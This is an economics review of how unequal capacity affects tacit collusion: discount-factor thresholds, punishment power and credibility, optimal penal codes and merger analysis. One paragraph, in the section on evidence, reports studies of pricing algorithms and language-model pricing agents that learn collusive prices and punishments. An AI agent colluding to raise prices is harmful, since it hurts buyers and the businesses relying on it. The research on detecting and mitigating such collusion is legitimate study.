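# Unequal Capacity and the Power to Punish in Models of Collusion

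## How the threat of punishment holds a colluding group together

In economics, collusion means that the members of a group keep their prices, or the terms on which they deal, above the level that competition would produce. They may have a secret agreement, or they may do it without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that tacit collusion need not involve any "collusion" in the legal sense.

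Unlike parties to a legal contract, members of a colluding group can't sue one another for breaking a price-fixing deal. As Asker and Nocke (2021) write in *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues*, a survey of the research, "No court will enforce an illegal agreement". The arrangement therefore lasts only if each member expects to lose more from the others' reaction than it would gain by cheating. Cheating, usually called deviation, means breaking the arrangement for immediate gain, typically by undercutting the agreed price. Punishment is the action the others then take to lower the deviator's later profits, typically a price war.

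If sellers met only once, none could be punished later for undercutting the others. Oxera's *The ties that bind* (2008), a briefing by an economics consultancy, gives an example with two firms. If both price high, each earns 10. If both price low, each earns 5. If one prices low while the other prices high, the low-priced firm earns 15 and the other earns nothing. Each firm earns more by pricing low whatever its rival does, so both price low and earn 5. This outcome is called the one-shot equilibrium because it is how the firms would price if they met only once.

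In a repeated game, players play the same game over and over and can see what happened in earlier rounds. A seller can therefore threaten to punish the other by making today's price depend on what the other did yesterday. But the players must not know which round is the last. If they did, nobody would have anything to lose by cheating in that round, so nobody would have anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give this as the classic result for games of fixed length, and add that real people seem to cooperate in long finite games anyway.

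### The basic condition

A member that cheats gains now and loses later, so its decision depends heavily on how much it values future profit. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a member gives to profit one period ahead. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and the same profit two periods ahead is worth 81. For a firm that can borrow and lend at interest rate R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R). A period is roughly the time the other members need to notice a price cut and respond, so slower detection lowers δ, just as impatience does.

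A member sticks to the arrangement if

one-time gain from deviating ≤ (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) × loss in each later period.

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ).

In a simple example, two identical sellers with no production costs serve a market of M = 100 buyers, each of whom wants one unit and will pay up to 1 for it. If both sellers charge 1 and split the buyers, each earns 50 per period. If one charges slightly less, it sells to all 100 buyers and earns almost 100 that period. From the next period on, the other seller cuts its price to cost, which is zero, and neither earns anything again. Undercutting therefore gains a seller about 50 once but loses it 50 in every later period. Colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting when 50 ≤ 50 × δ/(1 − δ), which holds when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

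The lowest discount factor at which collusion can be sustained is called the critical discount factor, δ*. When δ* is higher, collusion is harder to sustain because members must be more patient. For n identical sellers, Asker and Nocke give the textbook threshold as (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. The threshold rises with n because each member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to gain by cheating.

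A threshold of 1/2 is easy to meet because it corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period. If rivals can respond to a price cut within a month, almost any solvent firm is more patient than that. Taken literally, the model implies that two sellers should be able to collude in nearly every market. A 2022 MIT course teaches that tacit collusion is probably much rarer than the condition suggests, and that the likely reasons include unobserved price cuts, unsteady demand, cost shocks and antitrust enforcement.

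A deeper reason not to read δ* as a forecast is that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, some much better for them than others. This follows from the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin extended to players who discount the future. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting which of these outcomes a given industry will settle on. They instead use δ* to judge how features of a market affect collusion. A feature that raises δ* makes collusion harder.

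### What limited capacity changes

Each seller in the example could serve the whole market alone, but real sellers have a limited number of machines or hotel beds. Write k_i for the capacity of member i, the most it can supply in one period, and K for the total capacity of all members. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) starts from the observation that capacity limits both what a member can gain by cheating, since it cannot win more customers than it can supply, and what the others can take away from it afterwards.

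The second effect is to limit how severely the group can punish a seller. Suppose a seller's rivals can supply 60 of the 100 buyers between them. Even if the rivals give their goods away, the other 40 buyers can buy only from the seller. It can charge them the full price of 1 and earn 40 in every period, however long the price war lasts. This is its minmax profit, the profit a member can secure whatever the others do.

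In the model of Compte and colleagues, member i's minmax profit is M minus its rivals' combined capacity, or zero if the rivals can serve everyone. For the largest member, whose rivals have combined capacity K_-n, this is M − K_-n or zero. Two sellers without capacity limits can each push the other's profit to zero, which is why the price war in the first example was so severe.

The two effects work in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on the numbers. The table compares groups of identical sellers in the same market of 100 buyers.

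| Sellers | Capacity of each | Profit while colluding | Profit when cheating | Profit under punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no limit | 33.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 33.3 | 60 | 0 | 0.44 |

With two sellers of capacity 80, the gain from cheating and the loss in each later period both shrink from 50 to 30. These effects cancel exactly, so collusion becomes neither easier nor harder. With three sellers of capacity 60, any two can supply 120 units, which is more than total demand, so they can still eliminate the third's profit. The capacity limit then reduces only the gain from cheating, which makes collusion easier.

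Spare capacity can also have the opposite effect. Brock and Scheinkman (1981), in *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, studied equal sellers whose customers buy more as the price falls, and found that a cartel with hardly any spare capacity is weak. In an invented example, buyers want 200 − 100p units at price p, so the most profitable price for the group is again 1, with sales of 100. Two sellers each have a capacity of 52. A cheat sells 52 units instead of 50, a gain of 2. The worst the other seller can do is produce at full capacity forever, which puts 104 units on the market and lowers the price to 0.96. The cheat still earns 49.92 per period, so it loses only 0.08 per period, and δ must be at least 0.96 to deter it. This result depends heavily on the assumption about buyers. If the 100 buyers had a fixed need for one unit each, as in the table, δ* for the same two sellers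 would be 0.5.

These sellers all have equal capacity. If capacity shifts from the others to one member, the two effects no longer work against each other, because the larger member can gain more by deviating and the others can take less from it as punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues regard the effect of this asymmetry as less ambiguous than that of capacity limits in general. Compte and colleagues use it to derive a critical discount factor for groups of unequal members.

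### Can the others punish, and will they?

People who talk about a "credible threat" often conflate punishment power with willingness to punish, but a group can easily have one without the other. Punishment power is the amount of profit the other firms can take from a deviator, and it has to be large enough to deter cheating. Willingness to punish is whether they will actually do it. A price war usually costs the punishers money too, so they are willing only if punishing is in their own interest when the time comes. Ivaldi and colleagues list the two as separate conditions for retaliation to prevent cheating, and Oxera calls them effectiveness and credibility.

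Sometimes a firm is willing to punish a cheat because doing so also raises its own profit. In Oxera's example, a firm that keeps its price high while the other cheats earns 0. If it prices low too, it earns 5, and the cheat's profit falls from 15 to 5. The punishment is a return to the one-shot equilibrium, in which each firm is doing the best it can against the other.

Harsher punishments are harder to sustain because the rivals may be able to inflict them but be tempted to stop. In the earlier example, the rivals can supply 60 buyers. If the seller they want to punish has a capacity of 70, they can hold it to its minmax profit of 40 only by setting a price so low that it cannot do better by undercutting them. Selling 70 units at price p brings in 70p, so p can be no higher than 40/70, or about 0.57. At that price the rivals earn about 34 between them. But if the large seller charges its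 40 leftover buyers the full price, the rivals could raise their own price to just under 1 and earn almost 60. If they do, the large seller can undercut them and sell all 70 of its units at nearly the full price, so the punishment fails.

Theorists make punishing worthwhile by rewarding the punishers or by threatening them in turn. In a "carrot and stick" scheme, which Oxera credits to the economist Dilip Abreu and colleagues, all members fight a short and very harsh price war and then return to the collusive price. If a member refuses to take part, another round follows. Punishing is then worthwhile if the profits from returning to collusion exceed the losses from the price war. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the general logic as an endless series of threats, in which members punish a deviator for fear of being punished themselves if they don't, and so on. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated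 Games*, a set of lecture slides, that no such incentive can work if punisher and deviator have identical payoffs, because whatever hurts one hurts the other just as much.

Lambson (1987), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, proved that when firms with limited capacity compete on price, credible punishments can push their profits down to the level they can secure for themselves. But according to Compte and colleagues, that work dealt with firms of equal capacity. When capacities are unequal, a large firm has more sales to lose in a price war, and they suggest that it may be reluctant to join one against a small firm.

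The power and the willingness to punish were both at issue in a merger case. In 1999 the European Commission prohibited the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice, partly because it feared that the remaining large operators would tacitly collude. The Court of First Instance overturned the decision in 2002. According to Oxera's account of the judgment, the court doubted that the operators could punish effectively, because they bought flight seats and hotel rooms at least a year ahead. They would notice a deviation late and could add capacity only one season after it. The court also doubted that they would be willing to punish a competitor by flooding the market, which would have been expensive because an unsold holiday is worthless once the date has passed.

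Punishment is hardest to recognise when it costs the punisher least. A seller that cuts its price after a rival has cut first may be punishing the rival or just competing. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review of the literature, Dorner (2021) argues that a response is strong evidence of attempted tacit collusion only if it costs the punisher something in the short run, because a purely selfish competitor would make a costless response anyway.

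That ambiguity affects each kind of evidence differently. In laboratory experiments, the researcher sets the capacities and payoffs and can directly compare equal with unequal groups, though the players usually compete for modest sums. Records of cartels and mergers show real firms with substantial money at stake, but prosecuted cartels are what Asker and Nocke call a "heavily selected sample", and merger files often contain only a prediction of collusion, without an observed case. In simulations with pricing algorithms, a researcher can stop the training, force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Such tests are useful because high prices alone do not prove that a threat is sustaining them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations,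 while *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that five tests of another kind of learning algorithm found no punishment mechanism. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar tests to language-model agents. These agents can also write out their reasons for a price, so researchers can check whether they mention the risk of a price war, but mentioning that risk does not show that an agent would carry out a punishment.

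## Theory: how unequal capacities change the patience that collusion needs

Economists generally expect unequal sellers to find collusion harder than equal ones. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) still calls this the "conventional wisdom", and Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, see a clear consensus on it in recent theory. A central source on sellers with unequal capacities is the model that Compte and colleagues published in the *European Economic Review* in 2002. Earlier studies had mostly looked at equal sellers or at markets with only two sellers. Those cases are of little use for studying mergers, because a merger often makes the remaining sellers unequal, and a merger in a two-seller market leaves a monopoly.

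### The model

As in the earlier examples, each of M buyers wants one unit per period and will pay up to 1 for it, and production costs nothing. The n sellers have capacities k_1 to k_n, ordered from smallest to largest. In each period all sellers set their prices simultaneously, and everyone then sees them. Buyers go to the cheapest seller first and move on to the next cheapest when that seller has sold out. If several sellers charge the same price, the buyers can split among them in any way.

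Total capacity K is larger than M. Otherwise every seller could sell everything it makes at a price of 1, and there would be no competition for collusion to suppress.

A seller with 300 units in a market of 100 buyers can't sell more than a seller with 100 units. The model therefore counts capacity only up to the size of the market, M. This relevant capacity, k̂_i, is the smaller of k_i and M, and K̂ is the sum of k̂_i over all members. In many of the examples below, no member can serve the whole market alone, so relevant capacity and capacity are the same.

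Compte and colleagues then simplify the model by assuming that member i, which sells s_i units per period while the group colludes, keeps the same share of the market in a price war, so that only the price changes. Without this assumption, the harshest credible punishment would depend on every member's capacity and would be very hard to calculate. The assumption lets a single number, V, describe how bad a price war is for every member. V is the discounted average profit per period from the start of the punishment onwards, as a fraction of the collusive profit. If V is 0.8, the price war costs every member 20% of its collusive profit on average.

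The group can produce any V it needs with a carrot-and-stick price war. It drops the price to zero for some number of periods (possibly none), charges an intermediate price for one period, and then returns to a price of 1.

### The two conditions

Write K_-i for the combined capacity of everyone except member i. A member will take part in a price war only if it earns at least its minmax profit:

s_i × V ≥ M − K_-i (or zero, if the others can serve everyone).

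The other condition is that no member gains by undercutting. A member that charges slightly less than 1 sells its whole relevant capacity once, and then faces the price war:

s_i ≥ (1 − δ) × k̂_i + δ × s_i × V.

The weights 1 − δ and δ turn the one good period and the bad ones that follow into an average per period. Dividing by s_i and rearranging gives the comparison between gain and loss from the basic model of collusion, now in proportion to each member's normal sales:

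k̂_i/s_i − 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − V).

The left side is the gain from cheating as a fraction of normal sales. The term 1 − V on the right is the fraction of its profit that a cheating firm loses in each later period.

A harsher price war (a lower V) makes cheating less attractive, so the group wants V as low as possible. But the participation condition requires V to be at least as high as every member's ratio of the profit it can secure to its normal sales. Since V is the same for everyone, the member with the highest ratio limits how hard the group can punish anybody.

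Compte and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. If some V satisfies both of them for every member, the group can keep the price at 1. The critical discount factor therefore solves

δ*/(1 − δ*) = (largest proportional gain from cheating) ÷ (largest proportional loss the group can impose).

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the group divides sales in proportion to relevant capacity, so that s_i = k̂_i × M/K̂. Every member then has the same proportional gain from cheating, K̂/M − 1. The proportional loss depends on whether the smaller members could serve the market without the largest one.

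If they could (K_-n ≥ M), no member has any guaranteed profit, and the group can set V to zero. The equation becomes δ*/(1 − δ*) = K̂/M − 1, which gives

**δ* = 1 − M/K̂.**

Here the distribution of capacity matters only if it changes a firm's relevant capacity. With M = 100, groups of firms with capacities of 60/60/60, 50/60/70 and 50/50/80 all have a threshold of 0.44.

If the smaller members couldn't serve the market (K_-n < M), the largest member can secure M − K_-n. That is a bigger fraction of its sales than any other member can secure, so V = (M − K_-n)/s_n. Substituting the proportional value of s_n and simplifying gives a loss of

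1 − V = K_-n × (K̂ − M)/(k̂_n × M).

The gain from cheating, K̂/M − 1, is the same as (K̂ − M)/M. The excess capacity K̂ − M therefore appears in both the gain and the loss and cancels. What remains is δ*/(1 − δ*) = k̂_n/K_-n, or

**δ* = k̂_n/K̂,**

the largest member's share of total relevant capacity.

Total capacity therefore has no effect of its own in this case, just as the threshold for two equal sellers was 0.50 with or without a capacity limit. The two formulas give the same value when K_-n equals M. In general, δ* is the larger of the two values.

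### Three groups with the same total capacity

The table applies the second formula to a market of 100 buyers. Each group has a total capacity of 120 and divides sales in proportion to capacity. The middle columns describe the largest member (or any member of the equal group), with percentages of its normal sales in brackets.

| Capacities | Sales while colluding | Gain from cheating | Profit it can secure | Loss per period when punished | δ* |
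|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40/40 | 33.3 | 6.7 (20%) | 20 | 13.3 (40%) | 0.33 |
| 60/30/30 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 | 10 (20%) | 0.50 |
| 80/20/20 | 66.7 | 13.3 (20%) | 60 | 6.7 (10%) | 0.67 |

As long as sales are proportional to capacity, inequality makes collusion harder entirely by weakening punishment. The usual explanation also includes a larger gain from cheating, but in these groups that gain does not grow relative to sales. The largest member's gain doubles from 6.7 to 13.3 units, but its normal sales also double, so the gain is 20% of sales in all three groups. Its loss from punishment falls from 40% to 20% to 10%. Fonseca and Normann find the same thing in a simplified version of the model in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*. Increasing the largest member's capacity raises what everyone earns under punishment, while all the other effects cancel.

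Price wars become a weaker punishment as capacities become more unequal. At its threshold, each group can deter cheating with one period of low prices followed by a return to 1. The price in that low period is 0.40 in the equal group, 0.60 with capacities of 60/30/30, and 0.70 with 80/20/20. If the 80/20/20 group tried to price below 0.70, its largest member would do better to charge 1 and sell to the 60 buyers its rivals can't serve.

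The small members also face only light punishment. In the 80/20/20 group, each small member's rivals have a combined capacity of 100, enough in principle to take all of its business. But under constant shares a price war costs it only 10% of its profit, because any harsher price war would drive the largest member out. This result is partly due to the assumption that all members lose the same proportion of their profit, although Compte and colleagues reach similar conclusions when they allow any credible punishment.

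### Why sales have to follow capacity

A large member's temptation does become a problem when its sales are out of proportion to its capacity. Suppose two sellers with capacities of 50 and 70 share the same market of 100 buyers and agree to sell 50 units each. The larger one could sell 70 by undercutting, a gain of 20. Its rival can serve only 50 buyers, so the larger seller can always earn 50 from the rest. Since it earns the same 50 by colluding, it has nothing to lose from being punished, and no amount of patience will keep it from cheating.

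If the two sellers instead divide sales in proportion to capacity, the larger sells 58.3 units and the smaller 41.7. The larger seller now gains 11.7 by cheating and loses 8.3 per period when punished, since it can still secure only 50. The threshold is 70/120, or 0.583.

Could the group do better by giving the largest member even more? There is a real argument for it. The profit that this member can secure is fixed, so the more it sells under collusion, the more the others can take away. But the extra sales have to come from the smaller members, who then have more unused capacity and more reason to cheat. Compte and colleagues show that the second effect dominates, using two lower bounds on δ. Combining both conditions for the largest member gives

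δ ≥ (k̂_n − s_n)/(K̂ − M),

which falls as its sales s_n rise. Adding up the conditions against undercutting for all the other members, and using the floor that the largest member puts under V, gives

δ ≥ s_n/M,

which rises with s_n. The two bounds cross where sales are proportional to capacity, and both then equal k̂_n/K̂. No other division has a lower threshold. For the sellers with capacities of 50 and 70, giving the larger one 54 units raises the threshold to 0.80, and giving it 62 raises it to 0.62. So it costs the pair much more to be slightly stingy with the larger seller than to be slightly generous.

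Members who are more patient than the threshold requires can bargain over how to divide sales. At δ = 0.9, the smaller seller in this pair could sell anywhere from 32 to 48 units. Sellers with capacities of 55 and 65 could split the market equally if their discount factor were at least 0.75, although with proportional shares they would need only 0.54. An unequal group can therefore collude without dividing sales in proportion to capacity, but it has to be more patient.

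It is less clear how firms would arrive at proportional shares without talking. A cartel that meets in secret can assign quotas. According to Garrod and Olczak, several known cartels allocated sales by capacity, but tacitly colluding firms influence their sales only through the prices they set. At equal prices, buyers would have to spread out in proportion to capacity. Garrod and Olczak assume that they do, mainly to keep the model simple.

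### What the sellers earn without collusion

The same formulas describe what happens if the group never colludes. With K > M and K_-n < M, there is no stable set of prices in the one-shot game. If everyone charged 1, each seller would gain by charging slightly less and selling all its capacity. If prices were very low, the largest seller would rather charge 1 and serve the leftover buyers. In equilibrium, the sellers pick their prices at random from a range, so rivals can't predict and undercut them.

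The bottom of that range follows from what the largest seller can secure. If no seller can serve the whole market alone, the largest seller will never charge less than (M − K_-n)/k_n, because even selling out at such a price would bring in less than the M − K_-n it can get by charging 1. A smaller seller can therefore charge just under that price and be sure of selling everything. This guarantees member i a profit of

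(M − K_-n) × k_i/k_n.

In most of the cases considered here, it also equals member i's average profit in the one-shot equilibrium. In the 60/30/30 group, the largest member earns 40 and the others 20 each, the same as under the constant-share punishment, where every member gets 80% of its collusive profit. The group could therefore replace its carefully timed price war with a threat to stop colluding forever. Fonseca and Normann derive the threshold this way and get the same result, k_n/K.

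The two punishments always coincide for two sellers. With more than two, they coincide if the smallest member's rivals can't together serve the whole market, which is the condition Fonseca and Normann assume. All the groups in the table meet this condition, some of them only just. It fails with capacities of 10/50/60, because the two larger sellers can supply 110 units. The smallest seller then earns more than the formula gives, because it sells all 10 units unless both rivals undercut it and so can charge a higher price. Hirata (2008), in *Bertrand-Edgeworth Equilibrium in Oligopoly*, found the same pattern among three sellers whose customers buy less as the price rises. In such groups, a return to ordinary competition punishes the smallest member less than a constant-share price war would.

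The result for the largest seller holds more widely than the results for the others. De Francesco and Salvadori (2023), in *Bertrand-Edgeworth game under oligopoly. General results and comparisons with duopoly*, report that with any number of sellers, and with demand that falls as prices rise, the largest seller earns what it could make if its rivals sold everything they had. Nobody has fully worked out the equilibrium for the smaller sellers. That gap matters less here when K_-n < M, because the largest member then determines the threshold.

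Inequality weakens collusion by raising these one-shot profits, which complicates the claim that inequality is good for buyers. Without collusion, the average price per unit sold is 0.60 with capacities of 40/40/40, 0.80 with 60/30/30 and 0.90 with 80/20/20. A large seller whose rivals can't replace it has little reason to compete, and the others can then raise their prices too.

Which effect is stronger depends on how patient the sellers are. If δ is 0.4, only the equal group can collude, so prices average 1.00 in the equal group, 0.80 in the 60/30/30 group and 0.90 in the 80/20/20 group. Buyers would be best off with moderate inequality. If δ is 0.3, none of the groups can collude, and the equal group has the lowest prices. If δ is 0.7, all three charge 1. Compte and colleagues point out that when the smaller members have almost no capacity, total profits are close to the monopoly level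 even without collusion, so it hardly matters whether collusion is possible.

### Moving capacity between members

When the smaller members can't serve the market alone, moving capacity from one of them to the largest member makes collusion harder. The group can punish less, and the largest member's relevant capacity may rise as well. Moving capacity between two smaller members doesn't change the threshold, so it is 0.50 for both a 60/50/10 group and a 60/30/30 group.

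Whether new capacity raises or lowers the threshold depends on which member builds it. If one of the small members of the 80/20/20 group builds 20 more units, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.57, because the group can punish the largest member more severely. If the largest member builds the 20 units instead, the threshold rises to 0.71.

When the smaller members can serve the market without the largest one, they can punish as hard as possible, so the patience collusion needs depends only on the temptation to cheat. Giving any member more capacity that it can use then makes collusion harder. Moving capacity to the largest member has no effect as long as no member's capacity exceeds the size of the market. But if the largest member can already serve the whole market, the transfer can make collusion easier, because the small member loses capacity it could have used to cheat and the large one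 has no use for the extra units.

The effect of a fall in demand also depends on the members' capacities. With capacities of 60/60/60, a drop from 100 buyers to 90 raises the threshold from 0.44 to 0.50, because every member has more idle capacity to cheat with. With capacities of 60/30/30, the same drop leaves the threshold unchanged. If the largest member could serve the whole market alone, a smaller market makes collusion easier, because that member can take fewer customers by cheating. With capacities of 150/30/30, a drop from 100 buyers to 80 lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.57.

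### Mergers

A merger reduces the number of sellers, which usually makes collusion easier. If it involves the largest seller, it also makes the group more unequal, which can make collusion harder. Compare two markets with 100 buyers and three equal sellers, in which two of the sellers merge:

- With capacities of 150/150/150, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Each seller could serve the whole market, so the merger simply removes a potential cheat.
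- With capacities of 40/40/40, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.67. The merged firm has 80 units and faces a single rival with 40, who can do very little to punish it.

When the smaller members can't serve the market, any merger involving the largest member makes collusion harder. If the two small sellers in a 60/30/30 group merge, the threshold stays at 0.50 because their combined capacity to punish doesn't change.

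Compte and colleagues argue that collusion can be easier to sustain when firms are equal in size than when they are unequal. Yet equal markets look the most competitive on the Herfindahl index, one of the concentration measures that competition authorities often start with. The index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so for a given number of firms it is lowest when they are all the same size.

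Compte and colleagues are also sceptical of a standard remedy, which is to make the merged firm transfer some of its capacity to a competitor. Suppose the largest member of a 60/30/30 group buys one of the others, creating a 90/30 market with a threshold of 0.75. If an authority worried about the dominant firm orders it to transfer 30 units to its rival, the market becomes 60/60 and the threshold falls to 0.50. When the firms don't collude, the remedy lowers the average price from 0.93 to 0.80. But if their discount factor is between 0.50 and 0.75, it makes collusion possible and the price rises to 1. Compte and colleagues conclude that authorities should treat the danger of one dominant firm very differently from the danger of several firms dominating together, and they use Nestlé's 1992 takeover of Perrier as their test case.

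The thresholds measure only whether an arrangement would hold once the members had agreed to it. They leave out one ordinary reason mergers can help collusion, which is that fewer members may find it easier to agree.

### When a lot of capacity stands idle

When a group has three or more members and its total capacity is more than twice the size of the market, collusion can be easier if capacities are unequal. In a market of 100 buyers, three members with 100 units of capacity each have a total relevant capacity of 300, so the threshold is 1 − 100/300, or 0.67. If the same 300 units are split 50/50/200, the largest member's relevant capacity is only 100, because there are only 100 buyers. Total relevant capacity falls to 200, and the threshold to 0.50.

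The lopsided group does better because half of its largest member's capacity can't be used to cheat. The two small members still have 100 units between them, just enough to serve every buyer and drive the largest member's profit to zero. Any other division is worse for the group. With 70/70/160, the small members have more capacity than they need for punishment, and the excess only makes cheating more tempting for them, so the threshold is 0.58. With 40/40/220, they can no longer serve the whole market, and the threshold is 0.56.

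For three members and 100 buyers, the most favourable division of capacity depends on the total as follows:

| Total capacity | Division with the lowest δ* |
|---|---|
| Above 100, up to 150 | Equal capacities |
| Above 150, up to 200 | Any division in which the two smaller members can serve the market |
| More than 200 | The two smaller members have exactly 100 between them, and the largest has the rest |

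Inequality hurts collusion when capacity is scarce enough that the group needs every member's help to punish the largest one. The exception is narrow because it requires the right firms to have a lot of idle capacity, but a market with plenty of spare capacity is plausible.

### What the model leaves out

All buyers in the model are identical, and a lower price never makes them buy more. The exact cancellation of excess capacity depends on this assumption, as the earlier example of two sellers with 52 units each showed.

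How sellers compete also matters. Here they set prices, but in some markets they choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts. Madio's *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* studies that kind of competition with one capacity-limited firm and finds that collusion does not become steadily easier or harder as that firm grows.

In the model, a group also either charges 1 or can't collude at all, because lowering the price doesn't make collusion easier to sustain. Suppose the 60/30/30 group tried to hold a price of 0.9 by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium if anyone cheated. Cheating would gain the largest member 9 instead of 10, but it would lose only 5 per period instead of 10, since it could still secure 40. The threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.64. Real groups may well settle for something between full collusion and none, but the model doesn't explain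 when they do.

Capacities are also fixed. This is reasonable for a price war lasting a few months, but over several years firms can add capacity. Dividing sales in proportion to capacity gives colluding firms a reason to do so, because a firm with more capacity gets a bigger share. Garrod and Olczak mention two studies in which colluding firms choose their own capacities, but both cover only markets with two firms.

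The last assumption is that everyone sees every price. Garrod and Olczak drop it and let demand vary, so a seller with poor sales can't always tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand was low. When demand varies only a little, members can still detect every price cut from their own sales, and the threshold remains k_n/K. When demand varies more, the threshold rises and begins to depend on the capacity of the smallest member as well as the largest.

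## Theory: who will carry out a punishment, and who can be punished

The threshold k̂_n/K̂ depends on the simplifying assumption that every member keeps its usual share of sales in a price war, so everyone loses the same proportion of profit. A real group could instead design a separate punishment for each member that might cheat, and might then hold together members who are too impatient to collude according to the formula.

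### The harshest credible punishment

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that a group of n members needs only n + 1 plans, one for normal collusion and one punishment for each member. The group gains nothing by varying its response with the kind of cheating or the history of earlier offences. A member's punishment is the worst outcome for it that everyone, including the member itself, would go along with. It starts whenever that member deviates, however slightly. Economists call the full set of these punishments an optimal penal code.

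The group deters cheating during a punishment by restarting the punishment, as in a carrot-and-stick price war. If the plan is four periods of very low prices and a member cheats for a quick profit in the third, the group starts over from the first, which delays the cheater's own return to collusive profits.

*Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), also by Abreu, describes the harshest punishment that treats every firm alike when equal firms compete by choosing quantities. The punishment combines a stick that lasts one period with a carrot, which is the most collusive arrangement that the threat itself can support. It is harsher than a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium. Punishments that treat firms differently are much harder to work out. In a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), Abreu says that they have "a rather complicated structure" and that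 the description of them is less complete.

### A mildly unequal pair

Tailored punishments can help a group a lot if its members are only mildly unequal. With constant shares, the earlier pair with capacities of 50 and 70 in a market of 100 buyers can collude only if δ is at least 0.583. The following plan works at δ = 0.5. If either seller deviates, both charge 0.60 for one period and then return to a price of 1. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

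| | Seller with 70 units | Seller with 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Sales while colluding, at a price of 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Sales in the punishment period, at a price of 0.60 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Average profit from the start of the punishment | 50 | 30 |
| Minmax profit | 50 | 30 |

If the larger seller undercuts the collusive price, it earns 70 once and then an average of 50 per period. At δ = 0.5 this is worth 60 per period, the same as colluding. The smaller seller would earn 50 once and then an average of 30, which is worth 40 per period, also the same as colluding. Nor does either seller gain by abandoning the punishment. The larger one could charge 1 to the 50 buyers its rival can't serve, but it would earn 50 and then face a new punishment worth 50 per period. The smaller one could undercut and sell 50 units at 0.60, but it would earn 30 and then face a new punishment worth 30 per period.

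The pair can therefore collude at the same discount factor as two equal sellers. The improvement comes from punishing the smaller seller harder, which leaves it with 30 instead of the 35.7 it would keep under the constant-share price war.

This example affects how to read the older research on two-seller markets. In *Excess Capacity and Collusion*, Davidson and Deneckere (1990) studied firms that collude on price but not on investment. According to Compte and colleagues, they showed that unequal capacities make collusion harder for two sellers. But they assumed the punishment was a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium, which for two sellers is no harsher than the constant-share price war. Their 1986 working paper also covers how firms choose their capacities before they start colluding. The firms always end up with idle capacity unless they merely reproduce the outcome of ordinary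 quantity competition, and they have less idle capacity when they collude less.

Later work on two-phase punishments confirms that the example is not an isolated case. Dechenaux, in *Essays on collusion with capacity constrained firms*, constructed punishments for two-seller markets that hold both firms to their minmax profits for a wide range of parameter values, and that sustain collusion in some cases where the punishments in earlier work do not. Lambson (1995), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Nearly Symmetrical Bertrand Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that the harshest credible punishments "almost always" also hold firms to their minmax profits when the firms' capacities, costs and discount factors are not too dissimilar. Compte and colleagues cite Lambson's paper as showing that even slight inequality hurts collusion, but the pair above shows that slight inequality need not hurt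 collusion in their own model.

The two sellers also don't divide sales in proportion to capacity. While they collude, the larger uses 86% of its capacity and the smaller 80%. Lambson (1994), in *Some Results on Optimal Penal Codes in Asymmetric Bertrand Supergames*, found more generally that the largest firm uses a larger share of its capacity than the others do if no firm can serve the whole market alone and collusion is only just sustainable. Proportional shares are best for a group that uses constant-share price wars, but not necessarily for one that tailors its punishments.

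### When the large member refuses

A simple calculation suggests that tailored punishments could rescue very unequal groups too. Suppose a group could always hold a deviator to its minmax profit. A member with capacity k_i would then stay loyal if its collusive profit were at least (1 − δ) × k_i + δ × its minmax profit. The members' collusive profits add up to M, so adding this condition over all members gives

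δ ≥ (K − M) ÷ (K − the sum of all minmax profits).

In the 60/30/30 group, the largest member can secure 40 and the small ones 10 each. The limit is therefore 20/60, or 1/3. It is also 1/3 for the 80/20/20 group and for three equal sellers, so with perfect punishments, inequality wouldn't matter in these groups.

Compte and colleagues prove that such punishments are often impossible. Their result covers groups whose total capacity is below nM/(n − 1), which is 150 for three members and 100 buyers. In these groups, no strategy can sustain full collusion if δ is 1/n and the smallest member's capacity is less than (1 − 1/n) times the largest member's. For three members, that fraction is two-thirds.

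The 60/30/30 group falls under this rule because 30 is less than 40. At δ = 1/3, full collusion would require the group to hold a small member to exactly 10. The argument against this has three steps:

1. The small member can always undercut the large one and sell all 30 of its units, because the other small member can serve only 30 buyers. At a price of p this brings in 30p. To keep it from earning more than 10, the large member has to charge no more than 1/3 in the first period of the punishment.
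2. At that price, the large member earns at most 60 × 1/3 = 20 in the first period. After that, it can't possibly earn more than 60 per period, which it would get by selling everything at a price of 1.
3. With δ = 1/3, these profits average at most 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 60 = 33.3. The large member can secure 40 by charging 1 and ignoring the whole plan, so it refuses to take part.

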